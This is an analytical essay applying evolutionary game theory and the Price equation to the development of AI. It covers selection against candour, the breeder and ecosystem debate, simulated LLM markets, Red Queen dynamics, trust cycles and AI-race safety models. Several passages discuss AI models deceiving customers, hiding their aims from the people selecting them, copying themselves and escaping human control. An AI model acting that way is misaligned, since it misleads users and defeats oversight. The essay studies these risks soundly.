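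Suppose half of the AI models in use admit their mistakes 60% of the time, the other half do so 40% of the time, and customers prefer the less candid ones. Suppose also that every developer retrains its next model to admit mistakes 5 percentage points more often.

| | Share now | Relative fitness | Admits mistakes now | Admits mistakes next round | Share next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More candid models | 50% | 0.8 | 60% | 65% | 40% |
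| Less candid models | 50% | 1.2 | 40% | 45% | 60% |

The selection term is −2 points and the transmission term is +5, so the average rises from 50% to 53% even though the less candid models are winning customers. The average would fall only if retraining added less than 2 points per round. Redesign also affects the average more when a successful developer does it. A 10-point improvement from retraining would make the transmission term 6 points if only the developers of the less candid models retrained, compared with 4 if only the other developers did.

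The ESS conditions concern only the selection term, because they specify when a rare alternative can spread if copies are faithful. A behaviour can meet them and still disappear because developers stop building it. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025), a paper on the evolution of consciousness, makes the more general point that when the transmission term is much larger than the selection term, the outcome that selection favours is no longer stable.

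The Price equation is true by definition, so it can describe a round of change but cannot predict one without further assumptions. Its fitness term, w, counts actual descendants, so in a small population the covariance includes luck. The split between selection and transmission also depends on what counts as a member of the population. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the members, and regards learning within one training run as the development of an individual. Suppose a company trains ten candidate models and releases the most candid. This is selection if the members are the candidates, but transmission if they are companies, because the company's new model differs from its old one. Two writers can therefore disagree about whether selection is shaping AI simply because they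 count different things as members.

### The argument from domestication

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the evolution of AI has so far resembled the breeding of domestic animals. They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's three conditions, from which Hendrycks predicts selfish AI, but dogs in a breeder's kennel meet them too. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they hold that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and place AI far from the typical Darwinian case.

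Much of the change in AI is deliberate. Engineers can partly predict the effect of a modification, and they decide which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the choice of what to keep more important, since a breeder who keeps only tame animals will produce tame animals even if the variation is random. Engineers can also replace a whole design, whereas natural selection mostly makes small changes to what already exists. Developers copy ideas from rivals and older products, so lineages mix and a successful trait no longer belongs to just one.

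Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 was domesticated by that standard, because it did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which made meekness an advantage. If developers, customers and regulators reject AI systems that deceive people or seek power, those traits should likewise become a disadvantage. But domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

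Competition might still produce a result that no developer wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became safer in a competitive market because passengers and regulators demanded safety and accidents damaged airlines. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the bankruptcy of Pan Am. But an air crash is public, and investigators can usually find its cause. If a model slightly misleads its users, they may never find out, and its developer would then lose no customers over it.

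Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in more ways than an aircraft and that its workings are harder to understand, but they point out that breeders also worked without understanding heredity for most of history. As an example of what could go wrong, they note that potato breeders sometimes accidentally produced poisonous varieties. Control over reproduction therefore did not give breeders control over every trait.

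A model that knew how people were selecting it could also hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a model would have to be selfish already, so selection could not explain its selfishness. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's account of where selfishness comes from, but it does not make the model less dangerous. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

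### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) is less reassuring. Two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher wrote the paper, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that April. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They report that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even when the replicators are very simple. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

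They also doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that animal and plant breeders selected for traits that didn't affect the breeders' ability to control reproduction. For example, breeding cows for better milk doesn't make them harder to fence in. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could make a system better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

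Boudry responded in July with a commentary in PNAS, a condensed version of his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks Müller and his co-authors exaggerate how close it is. Chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code, people still choose the coding tests that decide which agents have successors. Müller and his co-authors had objected that nobody is in charge when thousands of users copy and modify open models. Boudry compares those users to the thousands of independent breeders who produced the various dog breeds. Because the users' aims differ, he thinks their models are less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

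The comparison with dog breeders is more persuasive than the one with chess programs. A chess program can only choose moves, so its record is weak evidence about systems that can run code or spend money. But differing aims protect against a selfish type only if that type isn't useful for most of those aims. If thousands of users all want an agent that completes its task despite obstacles, their separate choices could favour the same trait.

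In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI systems can test only outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in every 100,000 uses. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure, but ten million uses would produce about 100. If two candidate models differ only in how often they fail this way, the developer can rarely tell them apart by testing, so choosing between them does almost nothing to reduce these failures. The developer also has no reason to redesign the model.

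In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry accepts that this is probably true "and not without risk". He adds that for thousands of years dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits. Their success shows that people can shape common behaviour without understanding what produces it, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures. A breeder can stop breeding from a dog that suddenly bites, whereas a fault in an AI model is present in every copy from the first day.

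Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, which they regard as a possible step towards an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They would check a system for five properties:

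- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next.
- It has some way of varying them.
- Rewards, customers or attempts to shut it down favour some variants over others.
- It has access to an outside environment, such as the web or cloud computers.

A shop that copies its best sales agents each night has most of these properties, but it still controls the copying. By this test, a company could move gradually from breeding towards an ecosystem without ever deciding to give up control.

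### A simulated market

The domestication argument predicts that AI will acquire the traits people select for. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., October 2026) reports an experiment in which selection also changed a trait that nobody was deliberately selecting for. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In every round, they had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

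Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a 500-unit fine for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid nothing for errors but 1 unit for every token, or fragment of text, it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the Claude model that rewrote the prompts could plan for success, because none of them knew the payment rules and the agents received no feedback and had no memory.

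Rewriting could have changed the agents' behaviour even without selection. Claude might, for instance, tend to make any prompt longer and more careful. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a neutral condition with no payments, in which they removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. They ran each condition ten times. The table gives averages across runs:

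| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Original lineages left, out of 20 | Final share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

In the neutral condition, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 points. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs (p = 0.12), but it is large enough that rewriting alone may well have had an effect. The neutral condition estimates the transmission term of the Price equation, so some of the 57-point rise in the market that fined errors could also come from rewriting. Rewriting probably accounts for less than half of that rise, because the market replaced only 0.74 agents per round and so involved far fewer rewrites than the neutral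 condition. Its final accuracy was significantly higher than in the neutral condition, but its number of tokens was not. In the market that charged for tokens, selection lowered both accuracy and length despite any tendency of rewriting to raise them.

*Correlated traits.* Agents that wrote more also got more answers right, with a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was almost as strong without selection (0.78), so it comes from the model, which does better at arithmetic when it writes out the steps. This explains why charging for tokens destroyed accuracy. Suppose that relative fitness falls in a straight line as the number of tokens t rises, so that w = 1 − b(t − t̄), where t̄ is the average and b is positive. Then

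Cov(w, accuracy) = −b Cov(t, accuracy)

The fitness formula does not include accuracy, but selection lowers accuracy because it varies with t. By the end, the surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". Müller and colleagues' worry involves a similar correlation, between cognitive ability and control, but nobody has measured it the way Pilgrim and colleagues measured this one.

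In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the agents in the final round descended from a single original agent. This happened in none of the neutral runs, but those populations still lost about 13 of their 20 lineages through drift alone. The loss of most lineages is therefore weak evidence of selection without a neutral comparison. Here, the difference between the two conditions does point to selection, because the market that charged for tokens replaced agents at almost the same rate as the neutral condition.

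The 25 rounds were probably too few for the token market to settle. An agent breaks even there at 100 tokens, and the average agent was still losing 60 units per round at the end. In the market that fined errors, an agent breaks even at 80% accuracy, and average accuracy had already passed that.

The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some settings in a pilot. The agents did not trade or play games with each other, so the results are evidence about selection and transmission but not about whether a strategy is an ESS. In the market that charged for tokens, nobody penalised wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues expect inaccurate agents to do worse where customers verify the work, but in some fields customers cannot or do not verify it.

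### Reaching an equilibrium by reasoning

A human developer who saw accuracy collapse in this way could change the prompts or the prices. In the 1980s, the game theorist Ken Binmore distinguished two ways of reaching an equilibrium. In an "eductive" process, players work out what the others will do and choose their strategies accordingly. In an "evolutive" process, they get there by trial and error or by selection. AI developers can use either, so they can reach an equilibrium faster than selection alone would allow. If every developer recognised the advantage of a type that would take 92 rounds to spread by selection, they could all adopt it in their next release.

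Foresight can also lead developers to leave a stable state. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma with an 80% chance of another round, selection removes a lone tit-for-tat player from a large population of defectors. Two companies whose agents deal mainly with each other could see that mutual cooperation would earn them 25 each instead of 15, and switch together. One company might even switch alone, accepting a small loss in the hope that the other would follow. Selection cannot favor a strategy for its later gains, because it depends only on payoffs already received.

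Reasoning does not always settle which equilibrium to choose. In the stag hunt, two hunters who understand the game perfectly but doubt each other will both hunt hare.

Limited foresight can even prevent players from reaching an equilibrium. In the earlier market of five firms, profit per unit is 60 minus total output, and the Nash equilibrium is 10 units each. If each firm starts at 11 units and chooses its best output on the assumption that the other four will not change theirs, all five cut output to 8. Repeating the calculation takes them to 14, 2 and 26, after which they alternate between 0 and 30. Each firm calculates correctly given its assumption, but together they overshoot the equilibrium because they all adjust at once. Firms that expected their rivals to reason in the same way could go straight to 10.

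Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare selection with learning and deliberate search in a mathematical model. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds, and everyone who chose the other leaves no offspring. If action a succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share p of its members choose a. A lineage that always chose a would die out the first time the other action succeeded. When a share f choose a, the lineage loses this much growth per generation compared with the best possible behaviour:

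R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p changes to 0.8 while most of the population still has f = 0.5. The loss R is about 0.19 per generation. If lineages can't change their behaviour, the loss continues until a better lineage spreads. A lineage with f = 0.8 takes about 72 generations to reach half the population if it starts at one in a million, and about 143 if it starts at one in a trillion. Lo and Zhao prove that this can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour is rare enough. If members can learn and pass on what they have learned, the time needed to adapt no longer depends on how rare the best behaviour was. For example, if learning closes half of the gap between f and p in every generation, the loss falls by more than 99% after four generations.

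In the fastest version, agents also produce several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, this beats inherited learning alone, which beats pure selection. Producing more variants always speeds up adaptation, although on hard problems the gain approaches a ceiling.

These results assume the agents evaluate variants by the right standard. If they aimed at f = 0.3 by mistake, learning would raise the loss from 0.19 to 0.53 per generation, and a more thorough search would get them to that target sooner. Lo and Zhao show that selection on actual results can eventually correct such an error, but perhaps slowly. Foresight therefore helps an equilibrium forecast only if developers try to maximize the same payoffs the forecaster used. A developer who optimizes benchmark scores could move quickly and deliberately towards behaviour that its customers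 will later reject.

### Copying between rivals

Developers can also avoid the calculation by copying a competitor. The effect on selection depends on whom they copy. If the developers of the two groups of models in the first example copied each other until the gap between the groups halved, their models would admit mistakes 55% and 45% of the time. If the difference in fitness also halved, the selection term would shrink from −2 points to −0.5. But if the developers of the more candid models all copied the more popular ones completely, the average would drop from 50% to 40% in one round.

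Copying successful rivals is a form of selection, and it can be much faster than waiting for the less successful to fail. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users of AI assistants who imitate more successful users in their choice of model and attitude. Each choice also has a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random. The population fluctuates around a typical mix and never becomes completely uniform.

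*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents learn from rivals. The agents wrote programs that competed at Gomoku (a board game won by getting five stones in a row), Texas Hold'em poker, bridge and chess. After each round, every agent could read the match records, the ranking and its rivals' programs before revising its own. The spread of scores narrowed over time in poker and bridge, with correlations of about −0.8 between spread and round number. Fu and colleagues attribute this to weaker agents imitating successful ones. In chess, the spread tended to grow and average performance fell. The main experiments consisted of a single run of four rounds per game, so these trends could easily be due to chance.

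Access to rivals' programs did not reliably help. In Gomoku, the Claude agent's score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 when it could see them, and fell to 0.52 when it had only its own records. The GPT agent's score stayed near 0.5 with its own records but fell to 0.02 when it also saw its rivals' programs. In poker, two agents abandoned their own approach to imitate a rival. An evolutionary model in which players adopt a better strategy leaves out this kind of failure. Commercial developers usually have less information than these agents, because they can observe what a rival's model does but not how its developer trained it.

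## Rivals and environments that change faster than selection

Redesign and copying can bring AI systems to a predicted behaviour sooner than selection alone would, but by then a different behaviour may have the highest payoff. Rivals may have changed their systems, or new hardware, laws or tasks may have altered the payoffs. An equilibrium forecast is then accurate only if the population can keep up with the changing equilibrium.

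### The Red Queen hypothesis

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, in most of the groups of organisms he examined, a species' chance of dying out did not depend on how long it had existed. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, writes this as exponential decay. If N₀ species die out at a constant rate λ, the number left after time t is

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

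With λ = 0.1 per million years, half the species disappear in 6.9 million years, and half of the rest in the next 6.9 million. If species became steadily better adapted, the survivors should die out more slowly, so Van Valen had to explain why adaptation didn't help. He proposed that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are adapting too. His hypothesis is named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay where she is.

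A market can work similarly. Suppose two AI companies have equal shares, each improves its model by 10 points per round, and each point of lead adds 0.01 to a company's growth rate. Neither has a lead, so neither gains share. If one company stops improving, it trails by 10 points after one round and 20 after two, and after nine rounds its share has fallen from 50% to about 1%. The practice of improving can be stable in this market, even though no level of quality is, because a better model can always invade.

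The organisational theorists William Barnett and Morten Hansen applied the hypothesis to firms in 1996. They argued that a firm under competitive pressure looks for improvements, which then put pressure on its rivals to improve. In data on Illinois banks, they found that recent experience of competition made a bank less likely to fail. Experience from the distant past could make it more likely to fail, apparently because lessons learned against earlier rivals had gone out of date.

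The fossil evidence that extinction rates are constant is now in doubt. Nautilus reports that researchers at the University of Zurich refuted the claim for sharks and rays. But rivals can keep changing each other's payoffs even if extinction rates vary, and Solé cites more direct evidence that they do: the water flea *Daphnia magna* and a bacterium that infects it have changed over time in ways that fit the Red Queen hypothesis.

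Competition alone often does not produce endless change. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) explains that competing species tend to become less alike, which weakens the competition between them. Perpetual change is more likely between enemies, such as parasites and their hosts. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) found that all species adapted continuously in only a very small minority of the outcomes of a three-species game. AI developers might similarly avoid competing by specialising in different products, but people who attack AI systems and those who defend them cannot separate in this way.

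Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three patterns of change between enemies:

- *Fluctuation.* Parasites specialise in the most common type of host, so rare types gain an advantage and different types take turns at being common.
- *Escalation.* Each side benefits from having more of some trait. Camellias have evolved thicker fruit walls, and the weevils that bore through them have evolved longer snouts.
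- *Chase.* The victim can change in many directions, and its enemy follows.

A forecaster can predict the direction of an escalation, though not necessarily where it will stop. A chase is harder to predict because its next direction may be new. One pattern can also turn into another. In an experiment with a bacterium and a virus, escalation gave way to fluctuation, apparently because greater resistance had come to harm the bacterium more than it helped.

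The Court Jester model, named after the unpredictable fool of a medieval court, concerns outside changes. According to Solé, it expects rivals to dominate evolution over short periods and factors such as climate to matter more over long ones. However, *Decoupling speciation and extinction reveals both abiotic and biotic drivers* studies ancient relatives of crocodiles and finds that neither rivals nor outside conditions dominated. In AI, a new chip or law can arrive as quickly as a rival's next model, so forecasters cannot assume that outside conditions will stay fixed.

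### Following a moving optimum

Let θ be the most profitable value of a trait and z its average value in the population. In the simplest tracking model, the population closes the gap at a rate a:

dz/dt = a(θ − z)

If θ moves at a constant speed v, the gap grows by v per round and shrinks by a times its size. It stops changing when the two are equal, which gives a steady lag of

L = v/a

At that point, the population has the trait value that was best 1/a rounds earlier. If it starts at the optimum, its lag after t rounds is (v/a)(1 − e^(−at)).

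Suppose AI agents ask their users for permission before 80% of their actions, which is the most profitable rate. As users become more willing to delegate, the most profitable rate falls by 1 percentage point per round, reaching 20% after 60 rounds. If a = 0.2, the agents' steady lag behind that rate is 5 points, so they ask 25% of the time by round 60. An equilibrium forecast of 20% would be nearly right.

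If a = 0.01, the steady lag would be 100 points, which is more than the optimum's whole range. After 60 rounds, the agents still ask about 65% of the time. A forecast that they would be at the new optimum would be off by 45 points, even with the optimum calculated correctly, while a forecast of no change would be off by only 15.

Selection and redesign both contribute to a, the rate at which the gap to the optimum closes. If a model with trait z loses (k/2)(θ − z)² from its growth rate when the optimum is θ, selection closes the gap at a rate of about k times the variance of the trait. With k = 0.0004 and a standard deviation of 5 points among models, that rate is 0.01. If developers also retrain their models to close 19% of the gap per round, a rises to 0.2. Selection alone is slow here because the models are too alike, even though being far from the optimum greatly reduces a model's growth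 rate.

When the target is a rival, v is the speed at which the rival moves away. If AI tools let attackers change their methods twice as fast and defenders respond twice as fast, v and the response rate a both double, so the lag stays the same. Faster development therefore makes a forecast less accurate only if it speeds up the target more than the response.

An optimum that swings back and forth causes less trouble than one that keeps moving in the same direction. Suppose the best rate of asking permission cycles between 30% and 70% every 20 rounds. With a = 0.01, the population stays within about one point of 50%, so the average optimum is a good forecast. With a = 0.2, the population swings about 11 points each way and always lags behind the optimum. A new law can also move the optimum in one jump. The population then needs 0.69/a rounds to close half the gap, which is about 3.5 rounds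 with a = 0.2 and 69 with a = 0.01.

### Behaviour that changes its own payoffs

Players can move the optimum themselves by using up a shared resource. In 2016, Joshua Weitz and colleagues modelled this by coupling the replicator equation to an equation for the environment. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (2019) describes a cycle that can follow, in which defectors spread in a rich environment and degrade it. Cooperators then do better and restore the environment, which allows defectors to spread again.

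For AI, the shared resource could be public trust. Let x be the share of models that are honest and n the level of trust, from 0 to 1. A version of the model is

dx/dt = wx(1 − x)g

dn/dt = mn(1 − n)(2x − 1)

Here g is the payoff to honesty minus the payoff to deception, and w and m set the speeds of selection and trust. Trust rises when more than half the models are honest. Suppose wary customers check what they are told, so that honesty pays better when trust is low, while deception pays better when trust is high:

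| | Nearly all models honest | Nearly all models deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of honesty at the lowest trust | A = 3 | B = 1 |
| Advantage of deception at the highest trust | C = 2 | D = 1 |

If g varies evenly between these four cases, the population oscillates with growing swings when AD > BC. Under this condition, a small rise in the number of honest models near the rest point makes honesty more advantageous, which pushes the population further from that point. In the example, AD is 3 and BC is 2, so the swings grow. If B were 2 instead of 1, BC would be 4 and the population would settle.

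When w and m are both 0.1, a cycle near the rest point takes about 96 rounds, and each swing is about 40% larger than the last. If each round took seven weeks, the median time between changes of lead on Epoch AI's index, a cycle would last 13 years. Someone who watched for five years might see honesty spreading and mistake part of a cycle for a lasting trend.

If trust changed ten times faster, the cycle would shorten to about 30 rounds, but the condition for oscillation would stay the same. Speed matters more in other models. In *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) consider environments that grow, decay or have tipping points. They find that the outcome depends partly on whether the environment or the strategies change faster. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), resources vary from place to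 place, and the system stops oscillating and reaches equilibrium once they update quickly enough.

The trust cycle also requires honesty to outperform deception when trust is low. If wary customers cannot tell honest models from deceptive ones, they may avoid both. Deception could then outperform honesty at every level of trust, and trust would collapse without recovering.

### Tracking a slowly moving equilibrium

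Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, offers a result more favourable to equilibrium forecasts: when conditions drift slowly enough, a population can follow its moving equilibrium. His theory concerns lineages that pursue goals, control resources such as computing power, and decide how many copies of their agents to run. He makes five basic assumptions:

- Lineages compete for limited resources.
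- They choose their mix of agents to serve their goals.
- Better performance leads to higher fitness.
- Selection favours fitter types.
- New types are rare.

His stability results also limit how much types can reduce each other's fitness. If F is the average fitness, then

dF/dt = Var(f) + E

The variance term, Var(f), is the gain in average fitness from replacing less fit types with fitter ones. E is the effect of changes in the types' fitness as the mix changes. Vallier requires E to be at least −γVar(f), with γ below 1, so average fitness never falls while outside conditions stay the same. At γ = 1, he finds that stable equilibria can give way to permanent cycles.

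The earlier hawk–dove game does not meet this condition. When 10% of the animals are hawks, Var(f) is 0.058 and E is −0.086, so average fitness falls as hawks spread. The single-round prisoner's dilemma does not meet it either, because defectors lower everyone's payoff. The condition therefore excludes games in which selection leaves the whole population worse off, and many pessimistic forecasts about AI are based on those games. Vallier's claim that engineering an AI's personality fails under selection pressure also needs evidence from outside the theory that real AI markets meet the theory's assumptions.

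A population can still track an equilibrium when the condition fails. In the hawk–dove game with w = 0.1, a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, the population closes about 5% of a small gap between its share of hawks and the stable share each round. If the prize grows by 0.004 per round, the stable share rises by 0.1 percentage points per round, and the population lags about 2 points behind it. But the adjustment rate falls as the prize approaches the injury cost, to about 1% per round when the prize reaches 3.8, so a drift that was slow enough to track at first can become too fast.

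The assumption that new types are rare is doubtful for AI, since a developer can introduce many at once. Vallier extends the theory to cover innovation and finds that its stability results still hold under suitable conditions. Even so, a new type could move the equilibrium a long way in one step, and the population would then need time to adjust.

### Tournaments with a random player

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Six of them started with 24 agents, made up of two copies each of ten classic strategies and two LLMs, one from Google and one from OpenAI. Each tournament had five phases, with selection between them. A strategy's number of copies changed in proportion to the square of its score relative to the average, which made selection strong.

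In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put an agent that moved at random back into the population in each phase to keep the population from settling. They conclude that a little persistent noise can disrupt a cooperative equilibrium and that the more deterministic reciprocators disappeared. Their population counts fit this poorly. The mix of strategies was identical in the last two phases. Two strategies with fixed rules survived: Tit-for-tat and Grim Trigger, which defects permanently once its opponent defects. The strategies that vanished were Alternator, which plays the same way whatever its opponent does, and two that defect early to test their opponents.

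The random agent was also present from the start, so the others never had to adapt to anything new. Rounding could also explain some of the stability. A strategy with two copies keeps two if its score is between about 87% and 112% of the average, before any adjustment to the total population. In another tournament, where each match had a 25% chance of ending after every round, the number of copies of each strategy didn't change in five phases, but score differences of 10% could have persisted without affecting it.

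Comparing tournaments gives better evidence about tracking. The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated as the chance of a match ending after each round increased:

| Chance of ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini adapted its play without any selection, because its prompt gave the chance of the game ending. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating, and two rounds of selection eliminated it from the 75% tournament. A model that responds to conditions it can observe can therefore keep up with a changing environment even when selection is slow. Its disposition may stay the same, for instance if it always tries to maximise its score. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

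### Programs evolved against past rivals

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and Sakana AI, tested adaptation to new rivals more directly. It used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the programs, and a search procedure kept the more successful ones. Each round searched for a program that could defeat the winners of earlier rounds.

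For comparison, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved program did so against only 28% on average, so success against one fixed rival did not reliably predict success against others.

They then ran the multi-round process from 96 different starting programs. Over successive rounds, the winners did better against human-written programs they had never faced. Winners from separate runs also came to perform more alike against those opponents, although their code did not become more similar. Different designs could thus lead to similar behaviour, as different motives can.

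The outcome of this experiment stayed somewhat predictable even though rivals kept changing, partly because old rivals stayed in the game. After ten rounds, a new winner is only one of eleven opponents, so it changes the target much less than the first winner did. When each search used the last ten winners as opponents instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%. A security team that tests each new defence against every known attack might also see fewer cycles, while a company that responds only to its rival's latest product would be closer to the version with more cycles.

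The convergence was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. In their fitted trend, differences between runs decline with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so if the first ten rounds removed some amount of variation, removing that much again would take until round 100. The older programs never changed, whereas real attackers and competitors would.

### Fast and slow parts of AI competition

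Models' capabilities and the tasks people give them are among the fastest-changing parts of AI competition. A forecast of how much independence the most successful agents will have depends on both, so it could soon be out of date. Customers' dislike of being deceived may change much more slowly. If so, a forecast that honesty will remain a competitive advantage could stay accurate longer than one about any particular skill or product.

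Customers can punish only the deception they discover, so the payoff to honesty can change even if their dislike of deception doesn't. Suppose a deceptive answer earns a developer 1 unit and costs it 10 if the customer finds out. On average, deception loses money if customers discover 20% of it and makes money if they discover 5%. If customers' tools for checking models improve as fast as the models' ability to deceive, the discovery rate could stay at 20%. If the tools arrive several releases later, deception could be profitable in the meantime.

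## Safety choices in a race that ends

Customers can punish a developer for deceiving them only if they deal with it again, and rivals can respond to a broken agreement only while the competition continues. Cooperation that depends on future dealings therefore weakens as the end approaches. In AI, the company that ends the race by reaching some decisive capability first could also gain far more than it earned along the way. A company that skips safety work to get there sooner may face no later rounds in which customers or rivals could punish it.

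### A known last round

In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 7 instead of 5 in the first round and 3 instead of 5 in every later one. If the chance of another round is always δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so always defecting gives a higher expected total than cooperating only when δ is below one half.

Now suppose both players know that the match lasts exactly five rounds. Two tit-for-tat players get 25 each, but a player who cooperates four times and then defects against tit-for-tat gets 27, because the other player has no chance to respond. Once everyone defects in the fifth round, cooperating in the fourth no longer earns cooperation in the fifth. Against players who defect only in the fifth round, a player who defects from the fourth round on gets 25, while those players get 23 against each other. The same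 reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to the third round, then the second and the first, until nobody cooperates.

Players who reason this way can go through all five stages before the match begins, but selection goes through them one at a time. If each unit of payoff adds 0.1 to a type's growth rate, a type that defects one round earlier than everyone else needs about 66 rounds of selection to go from 1% to 99% of the population. All five stages take about 330 rounds of selection if each new type starts at 1% when the previous one reaches 99%.

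If the players don't know which round is the last and the chance of continuing stays at 80%, they can't reason backward from the final round. So it matters whether developers can foresee the end of the race.

### A race for one prize

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies evolutionary game theory to a race of this kind. Two companies each need to complete W development steps to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. Each round, they share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie.

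A company that follows safety procedures pays a cost c per round and moves at speed 1. One that skips them pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, so it finishes in W/s rounds instead of W. (Here s is a speed, not a growth-rate advantage.) But with probability p, a disaster destroys everything it has earned. Inspectors may also catch it, and then it earns nothing from the market in that round.

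Companies can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, which means playing tit-for-tat with safety as cooperation.

Han and colleagues call supremacy near when the prize per step, B/W, is much larger than b. In their main example B is 10,000, W is 100 and b is 4, so the prize is worth 100 per step. Leaving out the small market income, the average payoffs per round, in units of B/W, are:

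| | Against a safe company | Against an unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

Selection favours safety only under a stricter condition. Han and colleagues require safety to be risk-dominant, so both columns of the table count equally. Adding up each row gives 1/2 > (1 − p)(3s/2), or

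p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. If the probability of disaster is below 0.33, both companies gain by skipping safety. If it is above 0.78, safety is better for both and selection favours it. Between these values, both companies would be better off if they were safe, but selection favours skipping safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a revised version of the paper, calls this middle range the dilemma zone and argues that regulation is necessary only in that range.

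Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race. A company that is safe for one round falls half a step behind an unsafe rival and never catches up, even if it skips safety from then on. Inspections don't help much either, because they take away a round of market income but don't reduce the prize.

With s = 1.5, safety becomes an ESS once p exceeds 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.78. A population of safe companies can then resist rare unsafe ones, but a population of unsafe companies can also resist rare safe ones, which earn nothing against them. Above 0.67 the race is therefore a stag hunt. When p is 0.7, safety takes over only if more than 82% of companies start out safe. When p is 0.9, the share needed falls to 18%, but an industry in which nearly all companies are unsafe would stay that way.

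Adding companies widens the dilemma zone, because a single unsafe company can beat all the safe ones. With N companies, the 3 in the second threshold becomes N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). For s = 1.5, the second threshold rises from 0.78 with two companies to 0.88 with three and 0.96 with seven, while the first stays at 0.33.

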